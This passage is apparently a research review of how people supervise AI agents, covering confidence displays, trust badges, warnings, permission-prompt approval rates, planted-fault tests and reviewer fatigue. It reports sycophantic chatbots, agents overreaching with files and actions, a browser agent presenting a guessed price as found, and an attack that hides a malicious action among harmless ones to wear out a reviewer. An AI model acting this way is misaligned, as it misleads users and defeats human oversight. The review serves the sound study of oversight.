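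Training can improve the scores. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model to state, at each step, how likely it was to complete its task. The default reward for each statement was:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *Y* is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Stating the true probability earns the highest average reward. If the true chance of success is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.67.

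When Hathidara trained the model on recorded runs from three simulated environments, the AUROC of its confidence scores rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a simple formula using only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86 on the same runs and beat the trained confidence scores in two of the three environments. Part of the improvement therefore reflects how far along a run was. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained scores still had an AUROC of 0.63–0.81, while the untrained scores were near chance.

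In a further experiment, the model learned while acting in a simulated environment. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, it could often identify which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A developer using a display built on such scores might learn that database migrations need watching, but not which migration has just gone wrong.

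The score can come from a separate model instead of the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple model on signals from an agent's entire run, and it gave better estimates than competing methods on eight benchmarks. Because it uses the whole run, it seems better suited to choosing which finished work to review than to stopping a deletion mid-run.

### What people do with confidence scores

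Even an accurate score helps only if people interpret it correctly. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found little agreement about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the proportion of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One participant thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". For that person, a confidence display would discourage checking for the same reason a trust badge would.

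In the same project, 5,151 people each judged an example chatbot answer with a confidence indicator, sources, both or neither. The indicators slightly changed people's impressions, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. As with the certificate in the bacteria experiment, the effect may last longer for supervisors, who often don't find out whether an action was correct.

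*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) examined how uncertainty displays affect people's checking of AI answers, with mixed results. In the study, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI system whose answers were wrong half the time. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, another a single score for each answer, a third a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth uncertain words shaded in red.

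Shading words to show uncertainty made people agree with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Scores for each step didn't affect agreement, but people who saw them followed links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right.

People who saw the scores for each step checked less than people with no display, but both groups accepted about 52% of the wrong answers. Those who saw the scores also directed their searches better, searching on 34% of the questions where the AI was wrong and 16% of those where it was right. People with no display searched at rates that did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. The scores may have replaced some checks that would have found nothing. More accurate scores might have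 helped people catch more errors, because the ones they saw came from ordinary methods that often give high confidence to wrong answers.

People may also give an AI's confidence little weight. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers. How much it mattered depended on the quality of the explanation that came with it.

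### Showing the working instead of a score

A display can also show how a system reached its advice, so people can look for mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in their experiment with the automated vehicle adviser. All participants saw the adviser's final scores for each vehicle, and half also saw which hazards went into each score and how much each hazard changed it.

| Measure | With the working | Without it |
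|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice and judged its information correctly | 94% | 88% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 13.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds |
| Workload (out of 100) | 53.0 | 57.6 |

Showing the adviser's working stopped people from wrongly dismissing the less reliable adviser, but it did not help them catch the more reliable one's errors. They rejected 65% of the more reliable adviser's wrong recommendations with the working and 67% without it. The errors were visible on the screen, where a missing hazard symbol meant that the adviser had overlooked a hazard. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the working less closely when the adviser was usually right, although the experiment didn't record where they looked. The result for the more reliable adviser matters most for a good coding agent, which is also usually right.

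*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions for an agent that operates a computer. The interface helped people find errors faster. They also became more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

### Warnings about the whole system

Like a trust badge, a warning such as "This agent can make mistakes" stays the same for every action. It might make a developer more cautious in general, but it can't show which commands to check.

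Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warning banners on a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In this preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one stating that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

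The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two more explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but neither reliably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09. Only the drop in trust is statistically significant, but the effects are all nearly the same size. The result for willingness to repair the conflict is clearer. The strongest warning changed it by −0.01 standard deviations, and the experiment was large enough that an improvement of more than about 0.09 is unlikely.

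These participants were judging their own conduct, whereas people who supervise agents can open a log. A warning might have more effect when there is something to check. The experiment still shows why a fall in reported trust is weak evidence that a warning works.

Warnings can change behaviour when they are specific and hard to miss, like the full-page browser warning in the bank experiment. It appeared only when the site's security was in doubt, and people had to respond to it before they could continue.

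### When people stop noticing

Habituation means that people respond less to a sign as they keep seeing it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes users who repeatedly see similar AI disclaimers and come to treat them as "routine background text". Users may also come to ignore permission prompts this way. Participants in the sycophancy experiment had only one conversation each, so the experiment can't show whether even the small effects on trust would last through a month of daily use.

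False alarms also make people ignore warnings because ignoring them usually turns out to be right. Suppose a warning appears on 80% of an agent's faulty actions and 10% of its good ones. If the agent fails on 5% of its actions, about 30% of the warnings are correct. If it fails on only 1%, about 7% are correct, or roughly 12 false warnings for every true one. As the agent improves, people therefore have more reason to ignore warnings from the same software.

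Requiring stronger evidence before the software warns reduces false warnings but makes it miss more faults. If the agent fails on 1% of its actions, and the software flags half of those faults and 1% of the good actions, about a third of the warnings are correct. The developer may then assume that the unflagged faults are safe, as people did with unmarked false headlines.

People can stop noticing changes in live displays too. Kunze and colleagues cite research in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. To draw the driver's eye, their own display flashed red for half a second whenever its heartbeat sped up. A single 20-minute drive can't show whether people would still notice the flash after a month of seeing it every day.

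## How closely do people supervise AI agents today?

A badge can weaken only the checking that people would otherwise do, so its effect depends on how closely they supervise agents without one. Most of the recent data come from coding agents. People approve nearly every individual action, pay more attention to plans and finished work, and still miss many faults in the work they review. This evidence is more direct than evidence from the driving or website studies because it concerns people supervising AI agents, but none of the studies compared supervisors who saw a badge with supervisors who didn't.

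### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 1% of prompts deserved a refusal, a supervisor who refused 3% might catch all the bad ones or none. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for the same product. Refusals may have fallen from 7% to 3% because users became less careful, or because the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

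The figure for plans is also ambiguous, since people often reject a plan to get a different approach, not because they have found a danger in it. But the figure shows that the same users don't approve everything automatically.

Measuring a detection rate requires planting a fault, which Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

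That decline resembles the laboratory findings on complacency, but it may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the command tended to appear later for testers who clicked through prompts quickly, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of time spent working.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. In the earlier bank experiment, people who were playing a role ignored a warning more often than people using their own accounts, and the testers may have been less careful for the same reason. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas many real faults are subtle. The detection rate for developers at work could therefore be higher or lower than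 13.6%.

Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that would replace most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour. But he points out that the check still let 11% through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

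In the same test, the testers would have added little to the check. They refused six of the 116 commands that it allowed. Requiring both the check and a person to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better than these testers, who had to answer many.

Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

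Some supervisors let less through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who don't work in software. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of the 18 actions an agent proposed during a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people refused these 59.6% of the time.

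Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. An approval was also not always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were glad to have it done. But 12 let it read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

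Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files or having flaws that made misuse possible. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

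In signal detection terms, such a prompt limits the supervisor's sensitivity, and reading it more carefully doesn't help. This can't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly, because their prompts showed an obvious danger. The public reports can't show how often supervision fails, since people rarely write about uneventful days with an agent.

### Letting the agent run

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or told it not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so the number of prompts people see will probably keep falling.

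Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users automatically approved all of the agent's actions more often than newer users, but also interrupted it more. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops.

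Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, users shift their attention to where it is more useful as they gain experience.

The other reading is that experienced users have become complacent. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the same data by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase from 5% to 9% is in interruptions per turn, so if experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as beginners' turns, experienced users interrupt less often per action. Beginners who approve each action can also refuse a bad one at the prompt, which the interruption rate doesn't count.

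Nor does every interruption mean that someone caught a fault. In the February study, Claude sorted interruptions by their apparent reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| Supplying missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
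| The user's requirements had changed | 5% |

The first category probably includes most of the errors that people noticed, but also cases where they had simply forgotten to mention something.

The data also don't show that experience itself changed anyone's behaviour. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it and may have trusted it more from the start. Some beginners may have wanted automatic approval but not known how to turn it on.

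Some of the reduced supervision was probably sensible. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a separate sample from agents that other companies had built on its models. Leaving reversible actions unchecked may often do little harm.

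In the same sample, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Mistakes in complex tasks are usually harder to find afterwards, though the tasks aren't necessarily dangerous.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the strongest case for the pessimistic reading, arguing that long use of AI systems wears down the skills and critical thinking that oversight requires. If so, today's experienced users may supervise well only because they learned to program before agents existed, and later users may never acquire the same judgement. It is a position paper that draws on research about many kinds of automation and AI use, so it doesn't establish that these abilities have declined in people who supervise agents.

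Interviews give a better idea of what people pay attention to. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they worked with coding agents in the summer of 2025. Most worked at the same large company as the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, agreed on a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent in real time.

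Planning together may help explain why users reject so many plans. A design is easier to change before the agent has written the code, and the developers broke work into small pieces partly to make it easier to review. How closely they read the code depended on its purpose. One developer who worked on a large shared system said, "I read every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

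But many of the developers also treated a good plan as a reliable account of what the agent had actually done, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. So attention does seem to have moved from single commands to plans and results, as the optimistic reading suggests, but this is an improvement only if people catch the faults in those plans and results.

### Finding faults in finished work

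*Looks Fine to Me* tested how closely 36 people who could program in Python supervised a coding agent. Each used the agent on six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it contained a defect that the checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

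Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily reveal the problem, but testing a charge with an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

| How far people got | Silent defects, out of 71 |
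|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two by reading and editing the code themselves. The largest loss came between the first two stages. Participants did check, but often by rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to review its own work. They relied entirely on the required checks in only six cases.

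People usually didn't realise they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Better programmers fixed more defects. The six beginners fixed 17% and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that regular users develop a better instinct for when to step in, but it doesn't suggest that regular use had made them worse.

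The passing checks in *Looks Fine to Me* resemble a certificate because they accurately showed the result of a limited test. One participant said of these checks and some test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". But every participant saw the results of the checks, so the experiment can't show how much those results reassured people.

Seeing the agent fail may restore scrutiny, but only briefly. One of 12 regular AI users interviewed before the experiment recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11.

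That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the second group had only six people and some defects were much harder to find than others. Overall, people found about 40% of silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come first. Even if the effect is real, it will rarely help someone who supervises a good agent, because the agent will usually complete many tasks correctly between failures.

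Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became more relevant and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Supervisors at work seldom get such feedback.

Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had similar trouble with an agent that operates a web browser. The paper's three studies had 12 participants each. In the first, people supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead, which only three people noticed.

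The second study compared ways of summarising finished work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong answer had often focused on the agent's process, which they said seemed reasonable, and neglected the details where the mistake was.

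For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements into a new interface and added links to the evidence. A green check mark appeared beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
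| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (seven-point scale) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The figures in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* imply that the small gain in accuracy came only from two fewer false alarms, and that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. With the new interface, people also became more confident about the wrong answers they accepted, which gives them less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

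The researchers suggest that the green check marks may have contributed to this confidence. One participant said of the agent, "It just seems like it's 100% confident [with] the check mark". This study comes closest to testing a trust badge among those on how people supervise agents. But the new interface differed in many other ways, and with 12 participants the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost zero to very large.

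### What makes people examine a request

Practitioners say they pay closer attention when the risk is higher. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they didn't expect. About 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

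Other circumstances make them less careful. About a third said their attention to permission requests had declined over time. Interviewees also cited the number of requests, deadlines and the safety of an isolated test environment as reasons. One said they were "not going to read anything" when a delivery was due in three hours.

Some of these reasons for checking less are better than others. An isolated environment limits the damage a bad command can do, so checking less there is often sensible, but a deadline doesn't make a command safer. Familiarity could be a good or bad reason, because a person who has seen an agent succeed a hundred times has learned something about it, but may also just be bored with the prompts.

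In the survey, 57% also said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation, and 55% said the same if safeguards limited risky actions. The survey didn't cover certificates, but a certificate could encourage people to trust an agent or its vendor and to believe that the agent has such safeguards, even if they have never used the agent.

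These answers describe what people believe they do. About 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, and 48% said they read requests carefully. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command. The respondents and testers were different people in different situations, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were also confident about work that contained defects. Self-reports are therefore probably a better guide to what people consider risky than to how many faults they catch.

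### What a badge could still change

If supervisors catch few dangerous commands without a badge, adding one can't make them miss many more. The table applies the rates from Anthropic's test to several choices that a badge might influence, assuming that a coding agent proposes 10,000 commands and 1% of them are dangerous.

| Situation | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|
| The supervisor reads prompts as the testers did | 86 |
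| The supervisor approves every prompt because of the badge | 100 |
| The automated check reviews the commands instead | 11 |
| The supervisor turns off both the check and the prompts because of the badge | 100 |
| The supervisor picks an agent with 5% dangerous commands because of the badge, and reads prompts as the testers did | 432 |

If a badge made people stop reading prompts entirely, 14 more dangerous commands would get through. After 50 prompts, when testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands, the increase would be about five. Turning off a good automated check would let 89 more through, and choosing a worse agent would add 346. So a badge is likely to matter more when people choose an agent and a mode than when they answer each prompt.

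These choices also seem easier to influence, because people often make them before they have much experience with the agent. The certificate raised trust in the bacteria system at that same early stage. But nobody has yet tested whether a badge changes which mode people choose.

The argument is weaker for kinds of checking that catch more errors. People caught about 40% of the silent defects in finished code and 54% of the browser agent's wrong answers, so a badge beside a finished result could do more harm than one beside a permission prompt. The 13.6% figure is also an average, and people may differ widely. Perhaps every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the danger, or perhaps one in seven read every prompt and the rest read none. In the second case, nearly all the protection comes from a few careful people, so the badge's effect depends mainly on whether it makes them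 less careful.

Low detection also makes it hard to measure how a badge affects people's review of permission prompts. If a badge reduced the detection rate by a quarter, from 13.6% to 10.2%, an experiment with one planted command per person would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Each group would be larger than Anthropic's whole test. An experiment on whether people choose a mode that skips permission prompts could be much smaller. If a badge increased the share who do so from 25% to 35%, about 330 people per group would be enough.

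## How should an oversight interface show an agent's status?

An oversight interface should probably show an agent's status where people choose agents and decide how closely to check them, and leave it off the prompts where they judge single actions. Nobody has compared these layouts on a working agent, so this advice is an inference. Better evidence supports measures that keep people checking regardless of what the badge shows, though most of it comes from decision aids and simulated agents. Several of these measures help people catch more failures, but they can take extra time or lead people to refuse more good work.

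### What a badge should state and when it should lapse

On the developer's panel, "Certified" could be replaced with "Test-writing assessed by an outside lab on March 1. Database work not assessed." The note about databases is probably the most useful part because it shows people which work to check, as the information about context did in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment. But "not assessed" is less informative than "fails more often", since an agent may be excellent at work that nobody has assessed.

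A sensible rule is to show only the details that would change which actions the supervisor reads. The assessor's name, for example, matters to someone choosing an agent but hardly helps someone judge a deletion. More detail isn't always better. In de Almeida and colleagues' scenarios, a list of principles made a label more persuasive, and Chrome's security panel reassured people who didn't understand it.

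The badge should also show when the agent has changed since testing. Software can compare the agent's current model, instructions and tools with the tested configuration and display a notice such as "Model changed since testing" if they differ. Removing the badge would be a poor signal, because the bank customers in the earlier experiment still logged in when the padlock was missing. No one has tested whether supervisors check more closely after seeing a change notice.

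Frequent updates could make the notice so common that developers ignore it. If an outside lab tests the agent every 13 weeks and the vendor replaces the model two weeks after each test, the notice will be on the screen for 11 weeks out of 13. Limiting the notice to the affected work would help in some cases. For instance, a new tool for publishing code needn't cast doubt on the agent's spelling corrections. But a new language model could affect everything, so the only good remedy is to test it sooner.

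### Showing recent failures

A list of recent failures beside the badge would remind people that a certified agent still makes mistakes. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that an automated aid's failures affected people more strongly than its reliable operation did. But the participants experienced those failures firsthand, and reading about failures may have much less effect.

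The list also needs to show how many of the agent's actions the developer has checked. Suppose the agent has taken 2,000 actions and the developer has checked 40 of them, finding three faults. "3 faults in 2,000 actions" implies a failure rate of 0.15%, but the developer doesn't know how many faults the other 1,960 actions contain. "3 faults in 40 checked actions" is more accurate, though it could still mislead if the developer picked the 40 riskiest actions. Without the number of checks, an agent may appear to have the cleanest record only because its actions are rarely checked.

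### Where to put the badge

In the simulated market of good and bad AI systems, labels helped people pick better systems. That supports showing a badge on the page where a company chooses an agent.

The case for keeping the agent's status away from the approval button is more speculative. Spain's radar aid repeated its flattering name in every report, and people kept favouring it for the whole hour. The browser agent's green check marks may have made people more confident in wrong answers. Neither experiment tested whether moving the reassuring sign would make people check more carefully.

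Hiding the badge after the purchase would also remove information that helps someone supervising several agents divide their attention. A reasonable compromise is to show each agent's status in the overview where the supervisor divides up the work, and to show facts about the action in the approval prompt.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept a system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. In the first version, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

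| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people chose correctly more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, though they still did worse on those questions than people with no AI. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

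Forcing barely changed overall performance. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That gap may be due to chance, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes less reliance on the AI's correct answers as a drawback of this design.

Wrong rejections matter more when the agent is good. If these rates applied to an agent that fails on 2% of its actions, forcing a decision would correct about four more of the 20 faults in 1,000 actions but spoil the outcome of about 49 good actions. That is worthwhile only if a missed fault does at least 12 or 13 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected good action. A missed fault easily does that much harm when the agent is deleting backups but not when it is correcting spelling, so it makes sense to force a decision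 only before serious actions.

The effect of forcing also depends on the person. Buçinca and colleagues found that it mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who enjoy such thinking less.

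A coding agent's supervisor usually can't do the whole task themselves first, but they can predict part of the result. For example, before seeing which files a command will delete, they could write down which folders it should remove, so that a mismatch would be easy to notice.

An interface can also prompt reviewers to question the agent's plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental workload. But participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so a vendor that chose by asking users would probably have picked the less effective one.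 Doing both seemed to add no benefit and may have done harm.

### Training people on failures and planting more

Experiencing an automated aid's failures in training can prepare people for a real failure, but perhaps only one of the same kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they found out.

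In the main session, the aid worked perfectly nine times and then missed a fault. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. Each group had about ten students, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

By the aid's second miss, the gap had almost disappeared (22% and 18%). The warned students had now experienced a failure too, and they seem to have learned more from it than from the warning.

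When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, about 74% of the students followed it, and those who had experienced missed alarms did no better than the others. Conversely, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them monitor more closely when no alarm sounded. Training for a coding agent's supervisors should therefore include several kinds of failure, such as a false report that tests passed, a command that deletes the wrong folder and a task the agent silently leaves unfinished.

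These results only partly agree with the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training can't prevent automation bias. Experiencing failures did help people notice missing alarms. But a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to reject it, so more checking wouldn't have been enough for them.

Training may also wear off, which is a reason to keep planting failures during real work. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener whether they caught it. A coding agent's interface could occasionally present a dangerous command, block it if the developer approves it, and explain the mistake. This is untested as a routine measure for AI agents, but *Looks Fine to Me* gives some indirect support, since participants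 fixed more silent defects after seeing how well their earlier solutions did.

Planted faults make faults more common, so a supervisor should need less evidence before objecting. In the earlier model, where a miss counts 50 times as much as a needless interruption, a supervisor using the best criterion for a 1% failure rate catches 74% of faults and stops 9% of good actions. If planted faults doubled the apparent rate to 2%, and missing a test felt as bad as missing a real fault, the supervisor would catch 84% of faults but stop 16% of good actions. Over 1,000 actions, that means one more real fault caught and about 70 more needless interruptions, which is not worth it when a miss counts as much as 50 interruptions. Planted faults are therefore useful for supervisors who have stopped reading, but not for those who already check about the right amount.

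A company can also use planted faults to measure vigilance, though slowly. If a developer catches eight of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%. The company would learn more by pooling a whole team's results than by ranking its members.

### Letting status set the number of checks

A company can also set how much checking each badge requires instead of leaving that to each supervisor. It might require people to read every irreversible action by any agent, plus a random 10% of a certified agent's other actions and 30% of an uncertified agent's. The company then knows how much reading certification saves and can change the percentages when failures turn up. This suggestion is based on the earlier arithmetic rather than an experiment, and it controls only how many actions people open, not how well they read them.

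*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, May 2026) proposed a stricter version. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Under the proposal, each skill lists the kinds of action it may take and has one of four verification levels. The level determines when the agent needs approval for actions it can't undo.

| Level | Basis for the level | Irreversible actions that need approval |
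|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its list | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that try to cause damage | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within its list | Those outside the list |

The formal level is still an aspiration. Metere chose fixed levels over a continuous trust score because an agent might gradually argue its score upward, whereas people can audit and revoke a level. Nobody can raise a skill's level during a session, and changing the skill's contents automatically cancels its test result, a safeguard that an ordinary badge lacks. But the test result belongs to the skill, not the language model, so replacing the model apparently wouldn't cancel it.

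A skill passes the check only if its log of approved and completed actions matches the changes that occurred. In 27,000 simulated runs, the check raised no false alarms and found every mismatch that Metere had introduced. Those were all kinds of mismatch the check is meant to detect, so the result shows that the software works as designed, but not that "tested" skills are safe.

Metere acknowledges that the check can't detect wrong content written to an approved target. It also doesn't assess whether an action is wise. For example, a tested skill whose list includes deleting files in the backup folder could delete the wrong backups without asking anyone, and its log would still match the list. No people took part in the tests, and Metere works for the company behind the software, so the claim that fewer prompts will make supervisors more careful remains unproven.

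The case for fewer prompts comes partly from *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 study that treats attention as a limited budget. It simulates a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on *n*, the number of requests already reviewed, and *C*, the number they can handle before tiring:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity (*C*) of 25 is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% after 65 requests. On a set of 125 actions, sending everything to this reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through. Sending only the riskiest 64%, the best share for this reviewer, let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share rose to 72%.

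Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's limited attention. In another simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

The best share of actions to review is below 100% because the model assumes that reviewers tire in this way. No real reviewers took part, so neither 64% nor 72% is a target for a product.

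### Permission rules that people write themselves

Supervisors could set the rules for an agent themselves instead of relying on someone else's certificate. Existing products rarely make this easy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review they could neither inspect nor control.

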